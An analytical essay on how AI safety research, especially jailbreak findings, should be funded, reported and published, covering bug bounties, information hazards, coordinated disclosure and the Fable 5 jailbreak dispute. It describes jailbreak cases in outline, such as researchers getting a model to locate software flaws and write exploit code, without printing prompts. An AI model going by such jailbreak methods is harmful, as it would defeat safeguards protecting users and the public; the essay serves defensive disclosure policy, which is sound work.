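Anthropic's two sets of rules are harder to explain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company opened the cyber channel because the government had just forced it to withdraw a product, and that the severity of the risk had little influence on the decision. Software can also be patched in a way the human body cannot, which may have mattered. A jailbroken model that finds software flaws can help owners repair them, and Anthropic points to the security community's long-standing view that responsible disclosure of such flaws helps defenders more than attackers. This difference would justify more caution about publishing biological jailbreaks, but it does not explain why a researcher should need permission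 to warn OpenAI or Google privately.

### Who judges the reports

The company that pays a bounty also decides whether a report deserves one. Anthropic judges reports using an internal scoring guide and its "sole criteria and discretion". Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to announce that their models have survived outside testing, which gives them a reason to play down a serious report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their scoring guides in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and to let an independent expert hear appeals.

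According to Insurance Journal (2026), Anthropic said that testers in an external bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. This is evidence that the safeguards are hard to beat, but 1,000 hours is only about six months of full-time work for one person, and a well-funded attacker could spend far more. If those testers worked under terms like the ones in the biology programme, they also could not publicly dispute the company's account, which would make the result harder to trust.

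The testers presumably earned little from that search. Someone who spends 200 hours on a bounty with a 5% chance of winning $50,000 can expect $2,500, or $12.50 an hour. (The 200 hours and the 5% are invented.) Paying only for success saves the company money, but it may drive away skilled people who can earn a reliable salary elsewhere. A funder that wanted a thorough search could pay testers for their time and add a bonus for each serious flaw they find.

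Of the two critics, Rich Barton-Cooper works for MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. In Gleave's experience, companies listen but dispute how serious a flaw is, decide for themselves when to fix it and never guarantee that they will. Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025 and received only an automatic reply. People in their position also stand to gain from better terms for outside testers. The companies' published rules support the critics' complaints about non-disclosure agreements, but the critics' evidence on how companies treat reports comes mainly from their own cases.

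They suggest that some of the silence may come from the same fear of liability that can discourage companies from studying dangers. This is plausible but hard to check, and the silence could also come from having a small or disorganised safety team.

Their claim that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a biological jailbreak is slightly too strong. Anthropic's ordinary security bounty, which covers flaws in its software, excludes jailbreaks, but its policy gives an email address for reporting them. In the same policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish software flaws after agreeing the timing, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. Anthropic could make the same promise about reporting to other organisations to its biology testers without making anything public.

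Other developers offer less. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, which the company handles in private campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no programme. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a scheme built around individual reports is unsuitable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole family of jailbreaks.

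They would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. Researchers could also warn governments and any other developer whose models share the flaw. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to handle the reports and pay bounties with money from all participating developers. Pooling the money would also help with underpayment, since eight developers together would have reason to pay up to £8m for a flaw that is worth £1m to each of them.

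### Free computing for outside researchers

A computing subsidy can go to researchers outside the companies competing to develop AI. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered outside researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training open-weight models. The company had recently released two such models of its own. Its earlier research credits started at $5,000 and were for any project that used Tinker.

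Credits like these avoid much of the danger in Jensen and colleagues' model, because a university team is not racing to build a more powerful system. They also cost the company less than their face value if its computers would otherwise stand idle. But they cannot pay salaries, so a team with no money for staff would still need a grant. Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) also rule out any contribution to a university's overheads, and unused credits expire after 12 months.

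Some of the suggested projects are clearly dual-use. One would study whether researchers can train a model to become better at defending computer systems without becoming equally good at attacking them. Another would test whether safeguards survive when someone retrains a model specifically to remove them. That research could lead to open-weight models that are much harder to misuse, but it could also show attackers which existing models' safeguards are easiest to remove.

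Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants* guidance lists criteria for selecting proposals: whether they are relevant, feasible, simple and general, and whether any proposed test measures what it is supposed to. Like the Alignment Project's criteria, these do not mention the risk that the research could aid misuse.

Thinking Machines Lab has some control later, when researchers want to publish. Researchers own their results and do not have to publish them, but anything they publish must carry an open licence. If the work mentions the company or builds on its materials, as most research done with the credits probably does, they must send the company a copy and wait for written approval before publishing. The company could use this power to stop a paper that would help attackers, or one that would embarrass it by showing how easily people can remove its models' safeguards. The terms list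 no grounds for refusing approval and set no deadline for a decision, so a researcher cannot tell which reason is behind a refusal or delay.

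## The case for funding research but limiting what is published

A funder can pay for research without publishing all of the results. It could fund a study of how safeguards fail, share it with the developers who need it, and publish only an outline. The argument for limiting publication is that some true information makes harm easier, one careless publisher is enough to release it, and nobody can take it back once it is public.

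### True information that makes harm easier

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Several of the types it describes apply to AI safety research. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the exact wording of a jailbreak. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader can develop alone, sometimes just the knowledge that a thing is possible. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards the most harmful of many things that are already public. For example, a ranking of known jailbreaks by success rate saves an attacker a lot of searching.

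Deleting the prompts from a paper therefore removes the data hazard and leaves the other two.

Secrecy can also create an attention hazard, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, since the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. Another response is to do less of the dangerous research. A funder can choose this when it reads a proposal, whereas a journal editor sees the work only after it is done. Bostrom lists ways that information can do harm, but does not try to measure how common or serious they are.

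### Why one publisher is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why well-meaning people may release too much. Suppose N researchers have each found the same jailbreak. Each wants to do good, and will publish only if the benefits seem to exceed the harm. Their estimates contain random errors. If publication would really do more harm than good, and each researcher has a probability p of wrongly thinking otherwise, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

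1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the net harm from publishing is as large as a typical error in the researchers' estimates (one standard deviation). Then p, the chance that any one researcher publishes, is about 16%. The chance that at least one publishes is about 50% with four researchers and about 75% with eight, because only the most optimistic one has to favor publishing.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a possible example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than spreading the design would, so they pieced together the mechanism and published it.

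One remedy is for each researcher to be more cautious than they would be alone. In a version of the model where good and bad ideas are equally common, each of four researchers should publish only if the estimated benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero. Another remedy is to vote. With the same 16% error rate, a majority of five would wrongly approve publication about 3% of the time, compared with 58% if any one of the five could publish alone. These figures assume that the researchers' mistakes are independent, but researchers who read the same papers will tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a vote less useful.

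The curse also applies in reverse, to vetoes. If any one of four reviewers can veto a paper whose publication would do as much good as the jailbreak would have done harm, the chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it is again about 50%. A funder that gives every backer a veto would therefore suppress too much research.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and a vote among officials with access to the Pentagon Papers would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking them. But they suggest that people may remember successful acts of defiance better than failed ones, and that scholars of earlier centuries were perhaps too obedient. Today's scientists win prizes for being first, so they may need more restraint. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, takes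 up the concession about history.

Because publication is irreversible, researchers have a reason to wait while they are unsure how costly misuse would be. In the running example, publishing the finished safeguard brings the other seven developers £7m at a misuse cost of M. Suppose M is equally likely to be £1m or £10m. Publishing immediately is worth £1.5m on average. If the finder could first learn which figure was right, it would publish only in the £1m case, which would be worth £3m on average. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it costs the other developers less than £1.5m in lost protection, but only if the finder learns which figure is right in the meantime.

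### Between openness and secrecy

Researchers can keep back different things from different people.

| Option | What researchers keep back | Who can still see it |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Nothing | Everyone |
| Leaving out harmful details | Working prompts, code or test questions | The research team |
| Delay | Everything, until a set date | The research team |
| Coordinated disclosure | Everything, until a fix or an agreed date | Developers who can fix the flaw |
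| Vetted access | The full result, or its most sensitive parts | Approved researchers, developers or auditors |
| Classified work | Usually everything | People with a security clearance and a reason to know |

Leaving out details takes little effort, but a skilled attacker may fill the gap and an honest researcher may be unable to check the result. Delay alone helps only if someone else is working on a fix, so coordinated disclosure is usually better. Neither delay nor coordinated disclosure helps much with open-weight models. Vetted access can continue for years, but somebody has to check applicants and deal with leaks. Classification gives the strongest legal protection, but it excludes most academics and makes a safeguard hard to use, because a commercial developer's engineers would need clearances to install it.

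A team can combine these options. It might tell the affected developers immediately, publish a general description three months later and let approved researchers see the prompts.

In the running example, suppose five vetted developers, including the finder, get the safeguard and the misuse cost falls to £0.5m. Society gains £5m − £2m − £0.5m, or £2.5m. Open publication is worth £6m − M, so sharing with the five is better once M exceeds £3.5m. Below that, the three excluded developers' £3m loss outweighs the reduction in misuse.

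The £0.5m figure assumes that a leak is unlikely. If M would be £10m after a leak, the figure implies a 5% chance of one. If each of the finder's four partners independently had a 5% chance of leaking the secret, the overall chance would be about 19% and the expected misuse cost about £1.9m. Limited sharing would then be worth about £1.1m, still much better than the £4m loss from open publication. In every case, the finder needs a grant or some other payment.

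### What researchers do now

Cybersecurity researchers mostly don't report limits of this kind. *Recognition Without Mitigation* surveyed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. It found that 31 recognised the work was dual-use, but only eight reported a concrete countermeasure. Twenty-one teams released their source code, and another six printed attack prompts in the paper. Four said they had withheld code or restricted access for security reasons. The other 23 papers did not mention whether the code was available.

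Nine papers described getting around a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's developer. This omission goes back to the field's two earliest papers, one of them by the survey's authors. Researchers were much more careful about accidents in their own laboratories, and 49 of the papers described protections such as isolated test networks. The survey covers only what the papers report, so some teams may have warned a developer without mentioning it. Three teams did report contacting developers about dangerous abilities they had seen.

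Six leading security conferences now reserve the right to reject papers that neglect ethics. One, USENIX Security, requires authors to list what they did to reduce harm, or the harms that remain. The survey warns that authors could satisfy most of the new rules by describing a danger without doing anything about it. Conference reviewers also see the work only when it is finished, and the authors can post it online anyway.

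The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark of October 2026 shows what a more deliberate process looks like. Since nobody can recall published results, Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and judged it by its worst realistic harm instead of its typical harm. For each category of dangerous request, they considered:

- how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be
- whether the content has any lawful use
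- whether attackers mainly lack information or physical resources
- how sophisticated the likely attackers are

Maple and colleagues published an overall grade for each of the eight models and average results for each category of request across all eight, but withheld each model's results by category. Some of these results would help attackers choose a model, but the team also had a statistical reason for withholding them. The benchmark used only 24 basic requests per category, and the automated judge still made too many errors for the team to give proper margins of error.

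How much detail the team publishes depends on the subject. For weapons of mass destruction, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages across models. It had been equally cautious about child sexual exploitation, but child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse, so it plans to publish them later.

Most readers also cannot repeat the benchmark's measurement, because Maple and colleagues withhold the judge's component models, instructions and decision thresholds. One member organisation has, however, reviewed the attacks. By contrast, contributors to JailbreakBench, another set of jailbreak tests, must release their material openly so that others can reproduce the results.

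### What a funder can require

A funder has more influence than a conference because it can set conditions before the work begins. The most direct condition is that researchers send the funder a draft before publication, so reviewers can look for details that could help attackers. A fair agreement would list the grounds for objecting, set a deadline after which the researchers could publish, and allow appeals. The reviewers should decide by majority, since individual vetoes would block too much.

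Staged payment lets the funder change its decision as the work proceeds. It could pay the £2m for the safeguard in four equal parts and estimate M again after each one. If the estimate after the first stage was £10m, the funder could stop after spending £0.5m, or continue on condition that only vetted developers saw the result. It could also hold back the last payment until the team had warned everyone whose model shared the flaw. The funder loses most of this influence after the final payment, because a charity would be reluctant to sue a university over a paper.

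A funder that restricts a result also has to protect it from theft. It could require the team to encrypt its files, record who opens them and keep functional attacks off personal laptops. The grant should cover the cost of these precautions, because otherwise only large institutions could afford to apply.

In the United States, a publication review can make a research project subject to export rules. These rules restrict sharing certain technology with foreigners, including foreign students at an American university. They exempt fundamental research, which means research in science or engineering whose results the researchers intend to publish and are free to publish. A sponsor may still delay a paper briefly to check for patentable inventions or its own confidential information. But if the university gives the sponsor a general right to refuse publication, the project can lose the exemption.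 The university might then need a government licence before a foreign student could work on any part the rules cover.

Many AI safety methods are probably not on the control lists, so losing the exemption would often change little. But checking the lists takes time, and many American universities have policies against publication vetoes. Similarly, under a 1985 presidential directive, the government should classify federally funded fundamental research if national security requires control, and should otherwise generally leave publication alone. A funder can reduce the problem by reviewing drafts only to give advice, or by agreeing at the start to keep a few narrow items confidential, though the university's lawyers would still need to check the wording.

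The problem could already arise with AI safety grants. Thinking Machines Lab's grant terms require its written approval for most papers, so an American university that accepted them would have reason to ask whether it still qualified for the exemption.

### Cryptography from 1977 to 1981

American cryptographers had a similar dispute in the 1970s. Until then, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had employed most of the country's experts on codes. Then university researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The NSA feared that foreign governments would use the published work to protect their messages.

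In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to a professional society for engineers, warning that publishing cryptography research might break arms-export law. He said he was writing as a private citizen. Stanford's lawyers were worried enough that Martin Hellman presented his students' papers himself at a conference that October, to shield the students from prosecution. The following year, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the export rules to block such publications would be unconstitutional.

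Patent law gave the government a stronger power. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed an encryption device with support from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and applied for a patent. In April 1978 he received a secrecy order, under which he faced up to two years in prison if he discussed the invention. His chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order in June. A group of inventors in Seattle had received an order on a cheap voice scrambler at about the same time, and the government did not withdraw theirs until October.

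The dispute then moved to grants. The NSF was already sending cryptography proposals to the NSA for technical review. In 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, that it would not fund part of his project because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. Adleman objected, fearing that the NSA would control what he could publish. After the press reported the story, the NSF agreed to keep funding such research and paid for Adleman's work.

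The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted a legal power to restrict publication but also asked universities to discuss alternatives. In 1981 a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended voluntary review. Authors could send papers to the NSA before publication and were free to ignore any changes it requested. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought that even voluntary restraint would discourage research, and that the NSA should protect its position by staying ahead of other researchers.

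Voluntary review worked in a limited way. Many researchers took part, the NSA asked for changes to few papers, and the two sides could talk without threats of prison. But review could not stop a paper from coming out if somebody was determined to release it. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by Ralph Merkle, and Xerox agreed. A copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. As the unilateralist's curse predicts, one person was enough to make the paper public, even though the NSA objected and Xerox and Merkle had held it back.

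The secrecy orders backfired by bringing two obscure inventions to national attention. Public-key cryptography went on to protect online payments and private messages. The public does not know how much intelligence the NSA lost because of this openness.

### Bird flu and dual-use biology

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu tested vetted access. By 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had used American public money to make versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods, the first time it had asked for such cuts. Under this plan, officials would give the full details to scientists who needed them for public health.

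Nobody had a system for doing this. Officials would have had to decide which scientists in dozens of countries qualified, and how to stop them from passing the details on. Export controls made it harder, because they exempt openly published research but can cover the same information when researchers share it selectively. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting concluded that a workable scheme could not be ready in time and favoured full publication. The American board approved the revised papers in March, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both appeared in full by the end of June.

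The attempt to restrict publication came too late. The researchers had finished the experiments, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011. The argument over the missing methods then drew worldwide attention to their value. The episode did lead flu researchers to voluntarily pause similar experiments for a year, but it delayed the papers by only a few months.

The US government responded by moving the review earlier. In March 2012 it required agencies to check the research they funded on 15 dangerous agents for seven types of worrying experiment, such as making a disease resistant to treatment. In 2014 it gave universities similar duties and, in October, paused new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for work likely to make a potential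 pandemic virus more dangerous. Few projects went through that review, partly because officials had to judge in advance what an experiment was likely to produce.

In May 2024 the White House replaced this patchwork with a single policy covering more agents and more experiments, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered a new pause on funding for dangerous experiments and gave his science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but the office missed the deadline. Universities that had spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy no longer knew which rules they would have to follow.

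Reviewing research before it begins is better than disputing a finished paper, because a biologist can still change the experiment and an agency can decline to pay for it. But the American rules for biology depend on a list of dangerous biological agents, and AI safety research has no equivalent. The same jailbreak might expose instructions for making a nerve agent on one model and produce only a rude joke on another. The biology rules are also enforced mainly through federal funding, while companies pay for much of AI safety research.

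### A clearinghouse for AI flaws

The flu scheme failed partly because nobody had built it beforehand. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would be permanent. It would check the identity of people who report jailbreaks and grade each report against a published standard, with help from outside specialists. It would then warn all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give them a limited time to fix the problem. Afterwards it would pay the finder, help them publish with credit, and release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long each developer takes to fix them. This would avoid the open-ended confidentiality terms in today's biology bounties.

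Their model is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated responses to software flaws since 1988. No single company can indefinitely suppress a flaw reported there.

Researchers have been working towards something similar for AI since at least 2024. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, announced a call by 34 authors for shared reporting systems and better protection for outside researchers. The paper itself, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, names three obstacles: a lack of legal protection, weak reporting habits and too few places to report. Myers, in *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws*, wrote that the team was discussing a pilot "Disclosure Coordination Center" with possible partners.

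The first working piece is a website called FLARE-AI. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) designed it after comparing 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Their forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, so someone who wanted to warn several developers had to start again each time. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might share the flaw.

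A report can travel from FLARE-AI to CERT/CC as follows:

1. The reporter answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime, so the site directs those reporters to the proper authorities and does not accept the report.
2. The reporter fills in six required fields and, if willing, up to about 30 in total.
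3. The site turns the answers into a standard file that other computer systems can read, and suggests organisations that should receive it. By default it stores nothing, and the reporter can simply download the file.
4. If the reporter chooses CERT/CC, the file goes to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses for software flaws.
5. Specialists review the report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, they can also give the flaw a public identification number and publish a notice.

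FLARE-AI launched in July 2026 as a demonstration. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explained in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it could deliver reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Security researchers tested early versions using real flaws and helped improve the form, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Unlike the proposed clearinghouse, it does not grade jailbreaks, pay finders or make developers act.

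Any organisation that collects reports of unfixed flaws is an attractive target for attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not keeping reports, but the recipients still have to protect their copies. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people who report flaws could still face legal trouble for the testing that revealed them. An embargo on a flaw in an open-weight model cannot end with a complete fix, but it gives users time to switch models or add a separate filter.

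### Insiders and embarrassing results

Restricted release gives a lot of power to whoever decides whom to trust. Bostrom notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's view that access to secrets brings status and influence. In the running example, each of the three excluded developers loses £1m of protection. If the five approved developers decide who is admitted, they have a commercial reason to keep the other three out. Even a neutral system can favour large companies, since they can more easily afford the staff and software to process reports.

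A funder can limit this by publishing its criteria and basing them on security practices instead of size or reputation. Rejected applicants should get reasons and an appeal to someone who doesn't compete with them. The funder could also pay a trusted organisation to run a sensitive filter for small developers, who would get the protection without seeing how it works. Independent researchers without a well-known employer would still find it harder to prove that they are trustworthy, and some useful critics would be excluded.

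A sponsor might also use safety as an excuse to hide results that embarrass it. The best protection is to have separate rules for publishing the instructions for an attack and the fact that it works. An agreement could let reviewers remove a working prompt but forbid them, after a fixed period, to withhold which model failed, how serious the failure was or how long the developer took to respond. Someone independent of the sponsor should settle disputes by a set deadline, and the paper should be published if they miss it. In a few cases, naming the model would itself help attackers, particularly if anyone can download it. The reviewer would then need to give a specific reason for withholding the name and set a date for reconsidering.

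The MLCommons benchmark team has withheld each model's results by category. Employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA helped write the benchmark, so a sceptic could suspect the team of sparing AI companies embarrassment. But Maple and colleagues published an overall grade for every model. Developers could have prevented this only if their licences banned such testing, and none did. The team has promised to publish the detailed results, except those for the weapons category, once it can attach margins of error. If it can do so and still withholds the promised results, the suspicion will look much better founded.

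## Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders

Restricting a result makes sense only if publishing it would help attackers a good deal. Nobody seems to have measured the harm from misuse, M, for a real piece of AI safety research, but we can say what M depends on.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), who study the governance of AI, set this out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They treat publication as something that can help both sides, by amounts that vary from one field to another. Their main considerations are these:

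- Attackers gain more from a result if they can understand it and have the means to use it.
- They gain less if they already know it or would soon have worked it out.
- Defenders gain more if publication brings in people who can help to find a fix.
- A fix has to be possible, and it has to reach the people who need it.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how these interact. Suppose that attackers who know a certain jailbreak do £1m of harm a month until developers fix it. If a researcher publishes it immediately, attackers learn it at once and developers take f months to respond, so the harm is f × £1m. If the researcher tells nobody, attackers have a probability p of finding it themselves, and they then use it for u months before developers notice and fix it. The expected harm is p × u × £1m. Publication therefore does less harm than silence if

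f < p × u

With a one-month fix, six months of unnoticed use and a 50% chance that attackers find the jailbreak, silence costs £3m and publication £1m. If the chance is only 10%, silence costs £0.6m and is the better choice. Telling developers privately first usually beats both, because attackers then profit only if they find the jailbreak before the fix is ready. (The calculation leaves out whatever other researchers learn from the paper.)

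### The argument from software security

Software researchers mostly favour disclosure, and the formula suggests why. Vendors can often write a patch quickly, so f is small. Criminals and intelligence agencies search hard for flaws, so p is high. They can also use a secret flaw for a long time before anyone notices. Anthropic quotes the US government's view that responsible disclosure of a new flaw is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases. That view supports coordinated disclosure rather than immediate publication.

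Log4Shell, a flaw in the free software library Log4j, shows both sides of the argument. It became public on 9 December 2021, but attackers had reportedly been exploiting it since about 1 December, according to a joint government advisory reposted by Net Services Group (2021), so secrecy had already failed. Disclosure then drew many more attackers. ITPro's *Log4Shell* reports that the security firm Check Point counted 40,000 attempted attacks in the first 12 hours and 830,000 after three days. The increase is very large, but the counts don't show how many attempts succeeded or how many would have happened without disclosure.

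Software owners also took a long time to install the fix. MITRE's *Log4Shell and Endemic Vulnerabilities in Open Source Libraries* (2022) explains that many products contain open-source libraries that their owners don't know about. A flaw can turn up in new products months or years after a safe version of the library is released. Disclosing Log4Shell was probably still right, since otherwise only the first attackers would have known about the flaw, but it left owners who were slow to update worse off for a while.

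### Why AI may be different

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed their views on openness from software security without checking that the same conditions held. A software company can usually patch its product, but much misuse of AI is aimed at people and institutions, which are harder to change. If a paper shows how to imitate somebody's voice, for example, no update can make relatives better at spotting the fake. Shevlane and Dafoe want the field to learn from several other sciences and make its own rules, but they don't conclude that AI research should be secret.

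Jailbreaks are a mixed case because the developer of a hosted model can respond quickly but rarely removes the underlying weakness. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. A researcher who waits for a complete fix before publishing may therefore wait forever. Partial fixes can still be useful, because the remaining gaps may be very hard to find.

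Attackers' skills may also matter less than they did in 2020. Researchers have built systems that automatically turn published attack papers into working tests, so papers that only specialists could once reproduce may now be useful to more people.

Other features of jailbreaks favour publication. Attackers can look for jailbreaks without special equipment or access to the developer's code. If they would find most of them anyway, p is high and secrecy gives little protection.

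### The Fable 5 episode

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to agree on what a jailbreak gives an attacker.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 went to the public with what Anthropic calls its strongest safeguards so far, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

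Outside testers had already found some gaps. Trajectory Labs spent five days getting an older Anthropic model, protected by Fable 5's safeguards, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days, according to Anthropic's own documentation, cited in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

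Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reportedly gave its findings to the Trump administration. CNAS says US officials also heard of jailbreaks by several other companies.

White House officials told POLITICO that the government wanted Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*. They said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that the flaws were limited and that no company could make a model completely immune.

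On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* reports that, according to the company, the order cited national security but gave no specifics. According to CNAS, the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

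Anthropic then sent researchers and security specialists to the Commerce Department and trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during routine programming. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

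### How serious the jailbreak was

The administration treated the jailbreak as a threat to national security and described its source as a highly credible and trusted partner. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that the White House was worried about China gaining access to Mythos 5. This would have been far more serious than Fable 5 giving a few extra answers. Because the two models share a core, a jailbreak that removed all of Fable 5's safeguards could in principle have exposed the abilities Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

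Anthropic says nothing like this happened. It first called the problem potentially narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence. After studying the report, it tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried could produce the one exploit demonstration. One of them was Kimi K2.7. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes it as open-source, so attackers could have used it without help from either Anthropic or Amazon.

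Anthropic also showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. In her view, the researchers had asked questions that people defending their own systems would ask, and a useful model has to answer them. Techzine also considered the jailbreak minor at most, though it admitted knowing few details.

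This evidence favours Anthropic, but much of it comes through the company, which chose the comparison models and ran the tests. Its comparison covers only what the Amazon report contained. Officials may reasonably have worried that someone could push the same technique further, although Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His statement does not settle whether the original alarm was justified.

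The episode began with a private report rather than a publication, so it provides no direct evidence of what attackers do with published jailbreaks. It does show that confidential reporting can still do harm when nobody has agreed how to judge a report. Defenders were among those harmed, since Anthropic's security partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks or more.

### Anthropic's severity scale

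After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including other AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different attack tasks for which it works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
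- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique in the first place.

The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if the scores understate the danger, for instance because no fix is likely soon, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other features.

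*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a rating for how easily jailbreak techniques can be discovered. A technique that is already public gets the highest score, and one that an ordinary testing effort would uncover gets an intermediate score. A technique gets zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

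Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak after months of work and reports it privately. Say it scores 2 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 2 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability, a total of 5 (these numbers are invented). If the researcher then publishes it before a fix, discoverability rises to its maximum, D, while the other scores stay the same because the technique has not changed. The total becomes 5 + D, which may move the jailbreak up a level.

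If widely available models can already do everything a jailbreak allows, the jailbreak scores zero for capability gain and is rated CJS-0 both before and after publication. The jailbreak in the Amazon report would probably get this rating if Anthropic's account of the report is right.

A researcher who reports a problem confidentially lowers its score, so a developer might give it less attention than if the researcher had threatened to publish. Confidentiality also controls only what the reporter does. If several people have found the same technique independently, one person's silence doesn't make it hard to discover.

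### How the baseline moves

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show that a jailbreak's rating depends on when it happens. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If one found it today, the gain would be zero and the rating CJS-0, because the flaw is famous and every security scanner detects it.

Publication therefore affects the score in two ways. Publishing the jailbreak makes it easier for attackers to obtain. Publishing the software flaw that the model found gives everyone the information the jailbreak would provide, so the jailbreak no longer adds anything.

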